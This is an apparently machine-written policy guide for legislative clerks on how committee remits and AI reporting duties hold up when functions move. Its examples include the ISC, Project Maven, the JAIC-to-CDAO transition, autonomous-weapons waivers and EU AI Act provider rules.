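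A prime minister has some reason to resist a fully automatic rule, because a department may have only a handful of officials who read intelligence, and bringing all of its work under a secret committee would be excessive. A better clause would apply whenever an intelligence or security function moves, and would set a deadline for the decision. The function would be added to the committee's remit unless the prime minister refused in writing and gave reasons, so leaving a letter unanswered would no longer block the change.

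### Staff and budget

Adding organisations to a committee's remit achieves little if the committee has no staff to examine them. The ISC's annual report shows that the committee's staff fell as the organisations it oversees grew.

| | Around 2013 | Latest figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| ISC posts (full-time equivalent) | 15.1 | 9 (2024/25) |
| ISC budget | £1.84 million | £1.425 million (2024/25), then £1.363 million (2025/26) |
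| National Security Secretariat staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| Homeland Security Group staff | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

By 2024/25 the ISC had lost 40% of its posts and 23% of its budget, before allowing for inflation. The organisations it oversees were spending about £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee opened an inquiry into cloud technologies in May 2021 and was still collecting written evidence for it in the two years to March 2025.

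The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff and sets its budget, although the committee oversees two Cabinet Office units. Both sides agreed in 2013 that this was untenable. They planned to move the staff to Parliament, but that proved impossible, so the temporary arrangement stayed. In March 2024 the committee voted unanimously to set up an independent office, which will probably require a change to the 2013 Act. In *Cabinet Office*, Lewis (2026), the committee's former chair, raised the matter in the Commons and recalled the committee's concern about the Cabinet Office's dominant role in its affairs.

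The ISC's annual report describes "exceptional pressure" on its staff and a combination of shortages, poor governance and gaps in its remit that at times left the committee unable to perform its statutory functions. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the staffing figures are hard to dismiss, and a department that controls its overseer's budget can weaken scrutiny without intending to.

### The government's position and the 2026 review

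The government has since conceded much of this. In July 2025 the prime minister met the Intelligence and Security Committee, the first such meeting in more than ten years. According to the committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee’s Meeting with the Prime Minister*, the prime minister agreed to extra resources, and both sides committed to working together on the committee's scope and remit.

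In a written answer on 20 April 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said the department had agreed to the increase in budget and staff that the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) had requested (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Officials were working with the committee on an operating model, and the department was reviewing the memorandum. Any change would need the agreement of both the prime minister and the ISC. The committee had asked for 15 posts on top of the original 15.1, so a full office would have about 30 people, more than three times the 2024/25 figure.

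Jarvis did not say when the review would finish or which bodies might join the list. Three months later Andy Burnham was prime minister, so the person who made the July 2025 commitments had left the office. The ISC has already complained that the previous government did not consider itself bound by the undertakings of 2013. A clerk to the committee would do well to get the new prime minister's commitment in writing, with a date for completing the review.

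### Whether the AI Security Institute falls inside the remit

The Intelligence and Security Committee does not currently oversee the AI Security Institute. The eight bodies listed on the committee's website are the three intelligence agencies, the four from the 2013 memorandum and the National Cyber Force.

The AI Security Institute's subject matter is close to the committee's. A 2025 ministerial letter, the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, said the Institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias and freedom of speech to others, and cited a clear rise in AI capabilities relevant to national security. In March 2026 a minister at the science department, DSIT, told MPs that the Institute works with the national security community (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

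The Institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put it alongside two units that the ISC oversees, but did not bring it into the ISC's remit, because the memorandum lists those units and not the whole department. Judging by the Investment Security Unit, even a later move into the National Security Secretariat might not be enough. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally scrutinises the Cabinet Office, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which dealt with the Institute while it was in DSIT, no longer has an automatic claim to do so. Neither committee can routinely handle classified material, so either could ask about the Institute's budget and published research but would struggle to examine secret test results.

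The 2026 review is an obvious chance to fix this. But putting the whole Institute under the ISC would mean that its leaders answered mostly in private for its research, much of which is public. It would probably be better to add only the Institute's classified work to the memorandum and leave the rest to a Commons committee.

### Project Maven

The US Congress has a different problem because several of its committees already have a claim to oversee military AI. Project Maven shows how a transfer can strengthen some of those claims and weaken others.

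The Pentagon's intelligence office set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to surveillance video. Its software detects, tags and tracks people and objects, so analysts need not watch every hour of film. The Pentagon split the project in December 2022, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the Office of Inspector General of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). NGA, which analyses imagery and maps, took the geospatial part. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI across the Pentagon, took the rest. In November 2023 NGA's part became a program of record, a defence programme with its own line in the budget and the multi-year spending plan.

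The Maven Smart System is a separate product with a similar name. It combines data from many military systems on one screen, recommends weapons and shortens the time between finding and striking a target. Palantir supplies it, and NATO has bought a version. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, issued a memo ordering the Pentagon to make the Smart System a program of record as well by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports what the memo transfers.

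| Part | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, oversight and support | NGA | Maven Smart System program office in the CDAO |
| Security authorisation (the decision that the system and its cloud are safe enough to run) | NGA | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Contracts | Include a Palantir contract with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | An existing Army enterprise agreement |
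| Budget | No line of its own | Its own line, and a place in the five-year plan |

Feinberg argued that the change would create "clear lines of accountability", and the argument has some merit, because one program office will now have to answer for work that several offices had shared. A former senior defence official who complained to reporters about the Pentagon's secrecy still supported the plan, partly because accountability "seems to have been missing".

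The system may be transferred again, since the memo also calls for a plan that considers a permanent home for it in a new office for joint command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In the article, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the system raises questions on which Congress would want more oversight. Pentagon officials refused to explain how this transfer differs from the earlier one, citing operations security.

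Congress's rules are a fairly good guide to which committees can still oversee the system. The armed services committees of both chambers cover the whole Pentagon, so they keep their jurisdiction when a programme moves within it. They and the appropriations committees should gain influence, because a separate budget line gives them a figure to question, cut or attach conditions to.

The intelligence committees have a less secure claim to oversee the system. They could easily oversee whatever NGA ran because it is an intelligence agency, but the CDAO is not. House rules give the House intelligence committee jurisdiction over the intelligence-related activities of every department, including the military's tactical intelligence, so it can still oversee the system at the CDAO. The resolution that created the Senate committee excludes tactical military intelligence that serves no national policymaking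 purpose, so that committee has a weaker claim to a system that commanders use to choose targets. Both committees can still question NGA about the Maven work it keeps.

Agencies involved in intelligence activities must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of them, whichever office runs the system. But officials can dispute what counts as an intelligence activity, and it is getting easier to argue that the Smart System's uses fall outside that category. The former official told DefenseScoop that a tool for sharing information and a platform for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things", and was watching to see which one the system would become. In September the CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, described plans to extend the system to supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything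 app* (2026). If a committee relies on the intelligence label, its oversight may cover a shrinking share of the system.

Inspectors general audit agencies from within and report to Congress. NGA's inspector general loses oversight of the Smart System's administration, while the Pentagon's keeps it because both NGA and the CDAO belong to the Pentagon. The difference matters because the two inspectors general had just finished a joint evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven, issued on 10 February 2026, 27 days before Feinberg's memo. They found significant progress but no formal process at NGA for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities or planning their upkeep. They recommended that NGA write one, with milestones.

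NGA's inspector general can keep pressing NGA to do so, but has no authority over the CDAO, which will face the same question for the Smart System. The Pentagon's inspector general does have that authority, and already knows about the problem from working on the evaluation. Pairing an agency's own auditor with one who has wider authority is an easy precaution for any AI function that seems likely to move.

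To keep track, a committee should also ask officials which Maven they mean. "What happens to NGA's Maven is a question for me," Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, told DefenseScoop. She thinks the memo leaves NGA's programme unchanged, but advises checking.

### A committee tied to a subject

Congress once avoided most of these arguments by giving a single committee jurisdiction over a whole technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party.

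Three features made the committee unusually strong. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members didn't have to know what to ask for. A new act in 1954 extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic energy work and required any agency to supply information on atomic energy that the committee requested. The committee could also send bills to the floor of both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. Finally, under an early notice-and-wait rule in the 1954 act, agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries had to be submitted to the committee 30 days before they could take effect.

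In January 1975 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated reactors, and an energy research agency, which took over weapons and development work. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept its remit and went on overseeing nuclear work at both. A committee tied to the old Commission by name would have needed a new mandate.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted only two years after the Atomic Energy Commission was split up. Congress had split the Commission largely because it both promoted and regulated reactors, and the same objection applied to the committee. Its members had promoted nuclear power for decades while also overseeing it, and critics thought them too close to the officials and companies they were supposed to check. Public worry about reactor safety was growing. Other committees wanted a share of energy policy,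 which had become a major issue after the 1973 oil crisis, and several of the committee's most powerful members had retired. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation. The Senate divided its side of the work among other committees soon afterwards, and a law formally abolished the committee later that year.

That law is a useful model because Congress kept the committee's rights when it abolished the committee. It included a successor clause, which passes a right or duty to whoever takes over, so any reference to the joint committee in existing law now means the committees with jurisdiction over the subject. The energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to keep those committees fully and currently informed. The drawback was that no single group of members saw the whole nuclear programme any more.

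Copying the joint committee for AI as a whole would be difficult. In 1946 nearly all American nuclear work happened in one agency, using rare materials that the government controlled. AI functions are spread across every department, so a committee with exclusive rights over them would conflict with almost every other committee in the legislature. The design fits a narrower subject better, such as military targeting or the classified testing of advanced models. Any committee that covers one field for decades also risks becoming too sympathetic to it, so regular changes of membership would be a sensible safeguard.

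In June 2026 the British government agreed to seek a new Commons committee of this narrower kind, to scrutinise spending and programmes across the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, which maintains the country's nuclear deterrent. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), standing orders, rather than a statute, would establish the committee, and the prime minister would appoint its members. It would therefore lack the American committee's legal right to be told what is happening in the field it oversees.

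## Checking which government reporting duties survive

Once a committee has been assigned to oversee a function, it needs to know which reports officials must still send it. A reporting duty can lapse in a transfer without being repealed, because the law may name an office that no longer does the work. Someone has to check each duty against the new arrangement.

### How to read a reporting duty

Whether a reporting duty survives the move depends on five parts of its wording: who owes the report, what triggers it, who receives it, what is exempt and when the duty ends. The table uses invented wording for the fraud-scoring ministry.

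| Part | Wording likely to fail after a transfer | Wording likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | "The director of the Fraud Unit" | "The director of the Fraud Unit, or the head of any body that takes over its scoring" |
| Trigger | "When the Unit waives Directive 12" | "When any official waives Directive 12 or a rule that replaces it" |
| Recipient | "The Social Affairs Committee" | "The Social Affairs Committee and any committee that oversees the body doing the scoring" |
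| Exemptions | "Except defence agencies" | "Except secret details, which go to the committee in confidence" |
| End | "Until 31 December 2027" | "Until two years after the scoring stops" |

Whether a reporting duty survives a transfer can depend on a single word. Suppose the social affairs minister must report each year on "the ministry's fraud scoring". If the scoring moves to the tax authority, the minister can truthfully report that the ministry does none. If the duty instead covers "the government's fraud scoring", the same minister has to describe what the tax authority is doing.

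The safest wording for a reporting duty names the responsible office and adds a successor clause. If the duty instead falls on whoever performs the function, and three bodies share the work, each can say the other two are responsible, which a named official can't do.

Checking who receives a report is as important as checking who must send it. In American defence law, "congressional defense committees" means the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. A duty to report to "the Committees on Armed Services" leaves out the appropriations committees, which control funding.

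Exemptions can depend on the body, the type of system or its size. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, a category that excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A civilian system with fewer than 500 users a year would also be exempt from this assessment if it moved to the Pentagon.

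### Laws that carry duties across a reorganisation

Legislatures can't find and rewrite every old law when they reorganise a government, so they add general clauses. A savings provision keeps existing rules, contracts and legal proceedings in force after the move. A references provision makes mentions of the old body refer to the new one.

The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which brought 22 agencies into one department, keeps existing orders, regulations, contracts and licences in force until someone lawfully changes them. It also treats mentions of a transferred agency in earlier laws as references to the new department or the matching part of it. Statutory reporting requirements continue after the transfer "if they refer to the agency by name", so naming an agency, normally the riskier choice, was safe under this Act.

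These clauses cover only the transfers that the law itself makes or authorises, so they don't help when one agency hands an AI task to another by memo or contract. They also do little about who receives the reports. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that leaders of the new department were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, partly because the old committees had kept their claims to oversight.

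In Britain, the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 lets the government move functions between ministers by a transfer of functions order, without a new Act. The order can adapt existing laws so that references to the old minister mean the new one, and can transfer property, contracts and unfinished business. Either House can vote to annul most of these orders.

Many British duties can move between departments without an order. Acts usually place duties on "the Secretary of State", which in law means any of the secretaries of state, so the text doesn't need to change. An order is needed when the new minister is not a secretary of state, which can happen at the Cabinet Office.

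The reporting duty in the National Security and Investment Act 2021 survived the Investment Security Unit's move to the Cabinet Office. The Act requires an annual report to both Houses. A 2023 order dealt with the functions under the Act when the unit moved, and the annual reports continued. The move disrupted the information Parliament received less than it disrupted the committee arrangements.

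A transfer order moves legal functions between ministers. It cannot pass them to a police force or a company, and it does not carry over policies or promises. A clerk following the break-up of DSIT should therefore look for both the order and written confirmation from the new ministers that they accept the department's undertakings on AI.

### Laws that end reports automatically

Congress has periodically ended old reporting requirements in bulk, because officials spend time writing the reports and members often don't read them. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended most of the recurring reports on a 1993 House list in May 2000. Defence acts of 2015 and 2016 similarly made the end of 2021 the last date for many of the Pentagon's older recurring reports.

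A clerk who finds a useful reporting duty in an old statute should check it against the laws that ended many such duties at once, because the text may still look in force. Most AI duties are too recent for those laws to affect, but many have their own end dates. Transferring an AI function does not reset the end date, so the new holder may inherit a duty with only a few months left.

The U.S. House of Representatives still publishes such a list, the *List of Reports Which It Is the Duty of Any Officer*, which gives each report's subject, legal authority and expected date. It is a good place to look up all the reports a disappearing agency owes, but it does not list recipients or exemptions, so the clerk still has to read the law.

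### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to move AI into military use. The defence act for fiscal year 2020 required the secretary of defense to report on the Center twice a year until the end of 2023. Members of Congress wanted details on staffing, investment priorities and work with partners, according to MeriTalk's *Draft NDAA Includes Multiple Requirements for DoD IT*. The next year's act required the reports to also cover the Center's work on AI standards and the status of its military staff.

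In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary ordered the creation of the CDAO, which now also runs the Maven Smart System. The order called it the "successor organization" to the JAIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office opened in February 2022. Its then head told Congress that it also took in the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and an analytics office called Advana (Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*).

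The secretary of defense owed the report throughout, but its subject, the Center, was ceasing to exist. A memo can't amend a statute, so for most of 2022 officials could have argued that they owed Congress a report on what was left of the Center and nothing on the larger office. Members could have replied, with good reason, that the Pentagon itself had called the office the successor, but they would have had to argue the point.

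Congress settled the matter in December 2022. The text in AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022), from a database of AI laws, shows how:

- The report now covers the office of whichever official the secretary designates, under a 2018 law, as principally responsible for AI.
- The duty runs to 2026 instead of 2023.
- Any mention of the JAIC or its director in a federal law, regulation, guidance or other document now means that official or office.

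The last of these is a references provision for a single office, and it covers duties that the drafters forgot. It doesn't mention the other offices that the CDAO absorbed, so any reporting duties concerning the Defense Digital Service need a separate check.

The reporting requirement also became less specific. The report previously had to cover two named groups of projects, the National Mission Initiatives and Component Mission Initiatives. Afterwards it had to cover only "any initiatives". This was probably unavoidable, since the new office might drop the old categories, but it gave members a less specific report on a larger organisation.

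In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The reworded duty was unaffected because it depends on the designation, not the official's place in the hierarchy. For the same reason, it would not follow a project that left the office. If the Pentagon gives the Maven Smart System a permanent home elsewhere, as it is considering, the twice-yearly report would no longer have to cover it.

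The more urgent problem is that the duty expires at the end of this month unless a later law has extended it. In June 2026, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed new annual reports on the CDAO's work, including its progress against measurable benchmarks. The amendment defines the CDAO as the current officer "or such successor official as the Secretary of Defense may designate". This successor clause is weak because "may" does not require the secretary to designate anyone. If the secretary abolished the post and designated nobody, there would be no successor to report on. "Any official who performs those duties" would be safer wording.

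### Waivers of the autonomous-weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal rule for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, notes in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) that the section doesn't limit what the Pentagon may waive.

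Two older duties fill some of the gaps. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the same committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the newer section also extends those reports to cover legal reviews.

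Basumallik and colleagues found that the new duty requires the Pentagon to state how long a waiver should last, but not to tell Congress if it extends the waiver. A waiver meant to last six months could run for years, and might not appear in later annual reports either. They suggest requiring an update at each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

A second weakness matters more for transfers. Notice is required only when a Pentagon directive is waived. If an armed drone programme moved to a civilian border agency, the directive would not bind the agency, so there would be nothing to waive and no notice. Notices could also become rarer inside the Pentagon if officials loosened the directive so that fewer weapons needed a waiver. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Because a falling number of waivers could mean either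 more caution or a weaker rule, the duty to brief Congress on changes to the directive is the one to check first.

The president also interprets some duties narrowly. In the White House's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, he wrote that certain advance-notice provisions apply only where notice is feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers. Section 1061 seems less open to this objection because it requires notice after the decision. Notice-and-wait rules are more open to it, and a committee that relies on one should expect to face it.

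### Public inventories of federal AI uses

American agencies publish inventories of the ways they use AI, somewhat like the British algorithm register. An executive order of December 2020 started these inventories, and the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 made them a legal requirement for five years. That requirement therefore ends around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

The Office of Management and Budget, which runs the process for the White House, issued guidance in April 2025 that requires agencies to update their AI inventories at least once a year. The guidance covers AI that others run on an agency's behalf, so a change of supplier or host should not remove an entry. But it does not apply to AI in national security systems, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses.

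As with the British register, a function can therefore drop off the list by moving to an exempt body, in this case the Pentagon. A missing entry could equally mean that the old agency stopped using the tool, so a clerk should ask it where the work went.

Congress could keep the exemption but require the Pentagon to send the same entries to the defence committees in confidence. An entry could then move from the public list to the classified one without a gap in reporting.

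### Reporting duties in the 2027 defence bill

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could add a broader duty. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as drafted in May, would have the secretary of defense set up a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses, in which a system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without losing a contract for it.

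The committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 giving the number of incidents, the main trends and any recommended changes, but not the individual incidents. The duty would cover AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so it would continue if a system moved between Pentagon offices and end if the system moved to another department.

Under the same draft, the secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees and wait 15 days before reassigning or eliminating a cybersecurity function in a planned reorganisation. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would also have to give the committees a map of who holds each responsibility now, who will hold it after the reorganisation, and which responsibilities the law assigns to a particular office. These rules cover cybersecurity, not AI, but a committee could ask for a similar map before any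 AI transfer.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would instead write the review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. This would protect the review from a change of directive. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the existing waiver process. If the new law replaced that process, section 1061 could remain in force with nothing to trigger it, unless Congress also rewrote the trigger.

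Congress can also make a duty harder to ignore by restricting travel or money until officials meet it. The Senate bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The 2026 act already limits money for a joint command project until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The same act created a steering committee on advanced AI but attached no such condition to it. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, but the Pentagon did not have to tell Congress whether it had set the committee up.

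None of the 2027 provisions was law on 5 December 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House version included the AI incident programme (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step towards a package that may combine the defence bill with government funding, which runs out on 11 December (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators were still arguing over money for the war with Iran, and Thune said the text might appear that weekend. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

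### Six duties and one transfer

The Port Inspection Agency, a fictional American body, uses an AI system with 300 users to choose which shipping containers its inspectors open. On 1 July 2027 an executive order moves this work, without a new law, to the Military Cargo Agency, a fictional defence body. The new agency classes the software as a national security system on the first day.

| Duty | Who owes it | Recipient before the move | Documents a year | After the move |
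|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on containers held by mistake | "The Port Inspection Agency", on its own scoring | Homeland security committees | 1 | Lapses, because the agency no longer scores anything |
| Notice of a serious error within 30 days | "Any agency that scores cargo" | Homeland security committees | 3 | Survives |
| Spending statement | "The agency that scores cargo" | "The appropriations subcommittee that funds it" (homeland security) | 4 | Survives, but goes to the defence subcommittee |
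| Accuracy test results, until the end of 2028 | "The agency that scores cargo" | "The committees that oversee it" (homeland security) | 2 | Survives, but goes to the armed services committees |
| Inventory entry | Every agency except defence and intelligence | The public | 1 | Lapses |
| Privacy assessment before a major change | Every agency, except for national security systems | The public | 1 | Lapses |

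One duty survives unchanged, two survive with a new recipient, and three lapse. Officials could fairly tell Congress that it will still receive 9 of the 12 documents a year, but the homeland security committees, which know the subject, will receive three instead of six, and the public will receive none instead of two. In January 2029 the accuracy results will also stop, leaving Congress with seven documents a year.

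If Congress had made the transfer by law and added a references provision like the one for the JAIC, the report on mistaken holds would have passed to the Military Cargo Agency, and the total would be 10. The provision would not preserve the inventory entry or the privacy assessment, because it changes which body a law refers to, not the exemptions. Those two would need a specific amendment or a commitment from the agency to keep publishing what it safely can.

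The homeland security committees should also ask for copies of the accuracy results. Otherwise, they would learn that the system had made a serious error but not whether it had been getting worse. The armed services committees would have the opposite problem, since they would receive the accuracy results but no error notices.

A committee can draw up the same table before a move. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and wants to choose a leader for nomination by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Waiver notices should survive the change, because the whole department must send them. A duty that applies only to the CDAO would not cover projects that move to the new command, and Congress has several months to amend it.

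## Checking which duties survive when a model or its developer changes hands

Companies that build AI also owe reports and records, mostly to regulators. When a company sells a model or goes bankrupt, these duties can lapse without any government decision for a committee to question.

Which duties survive depends first on the form of the deal, and only then on AI law. If an investor buys the shares of Alder, the first supplier in the benefits example, Alder remains the same legal person and keeps its obligations. In a full merger, company law normally passes the absorbed company's obligations to the one that remains. But a buyer can also take only the model, the brand and the customer contracts, and leave the old company with its debts. Duties are most likely to be lost in these asset sales and in licences, because the law may place a duty on one company while another controls the model.

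The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. It puts fewer on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on public benefits, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are often built into other products. California's law covers only the developers of very large models.

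| Event | High-risk system (EU) | General-purpose model (EU) | Very large model (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys the developer's shares | Same provider | Same provider | Same developer |
| Buyer takes the product and puts its own name on it | Buyer becomes provider | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developer licenses it to another company | Developer, unless the licensee puts its own name on it | Usually the developer | Developer |
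| Another company fine-tunes it (trains it further) | That company, if the change is substantial | That company, if it uses more than about a third of the original computing power | That company, if its own training is large enough |
| Developer merges into another company | Remaining company | Remaining company | Remaining company |
| Developer goes bankrupt | Each member state sets rules for the records | No specific rule | No specific rule |

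### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which stays high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

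A ministry can therefore become a provider. If the benefits ministry bought a general chatbot and used it to rank claims for investigation, it would probably meet the third condition. It would then be responsible for the documentation, quality controls and registration that the law normally requires of a software company.

The first condition is subject to any contract that allocates the obligations differently, so a committee needs to see the contract as well as the name on the product. The condition is also harder to apply when a buyer acquires the old brand with the system and changes nothing, because the buyer now owns the trademark but didn't put it on the product.

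The first provider loses that role only for the system that changed. If Alder supplied 20 ministries and one of them altered its copy, Alder would still be responsible for the other 19 copies. It would also have to help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added this list and made refusing to help punishable under the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

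Under an exception the Omnibus kept, the first provider has no handover duty if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that restriction in its standard terms, and the ministry in the example would then have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to meet them. Even where the exception doesn't apply, the first provider can invoke trade secrets.

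Article 25 also doesn't help when a new supplier brings its own system, as Birch did, so Alder owes Birch nothing. If the ministry wants Birch to learn from the old model's failures, its contract with Alder has to require Alder to share that information.

It is still hard to tell which changes count as substantial. Under the Act, this depends on whether the first provider planned for the change in its original assessment, and whether the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published in June by the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

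None of these rules binds anyone yet. The Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use on the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and a change of owner alone does not end the exemption. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. So if Alder installed its fraud model in mid-2027 and sold it unchanged two years later, both companies might be exempt from these duties until August 2030.

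A sale can also change the regulator, because the AI Office generally supervises a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or group develops both.

### Ten years of records

The EU AI Act allows for the possibility that a high-risk system will outlast its developer. *Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep certain records for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management system records, the EU declaration of conformity and, where an outside assessor was involved, records of the changes it approved and of its decisions. The list does not include records of the system's individual decisions, such as which claims it flagged.

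The provider keeps these records for national regulators. A parliamentary committee has to ask the regulator for them or use its own power to demand papers.

If Alder put its model on the market on 1 March 2028, it would have to keep the records until 1 March 2038. If it went bankrupt in March 2031, nobody would be left to keep them for the remaining seven years. The Act requires each member state to set the conditions under which the records stay available when a provider on its territory, or a foreign provider's representative there, goes bankrupt or stops operating. A French ministry with an Irish supplier would therefore depend on Irish rules.

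This is the only point in the Act where a national parliament can write the successor clause itself. A sensible rule would require the liquidator to deposit a copy of the records with the regulator before selling anything, because after selling everything it has little money or reason to store old files. Parliaments have until December 2027 to agree one, and a committee could ask its government now what it plans.

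Article 18 requires "the provider" to keep records, so a company that loses that status under Article 25 arguably loses the duty too. The new provider would receive enough documentation to assess compliance, but this may not include all the records of the earlier version that a claimant harmed before the modification would need.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement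 on them.

Because such a change is hard to measure, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator, counted in the arithmetic operations used for training. A company normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the operations that went into the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

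| Original training (operations) | Systemic risk presumed | Threshold if the modifier knows the original figure | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | No | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold in the first row is 60 times lower for a modifier who doesn't know the original figure. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore push duties onto its customers, although a customer who can make a reasonable estimate avoids this.

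The rule seems to miss gradual change. Suppose three companies modify the model in the second row one after another, each using 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they use 90% as much compute as the original training, but each uses only 30%, so none passes the threshold. The Commission could still find that one of them had changed the model significantly, since the threshold is only an indicator. But it would first have to notice the change, and none of the three would have had to notify it.

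A company that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used, not the model's whole history. If the model has systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on the full duties to assess and reduce those risks and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

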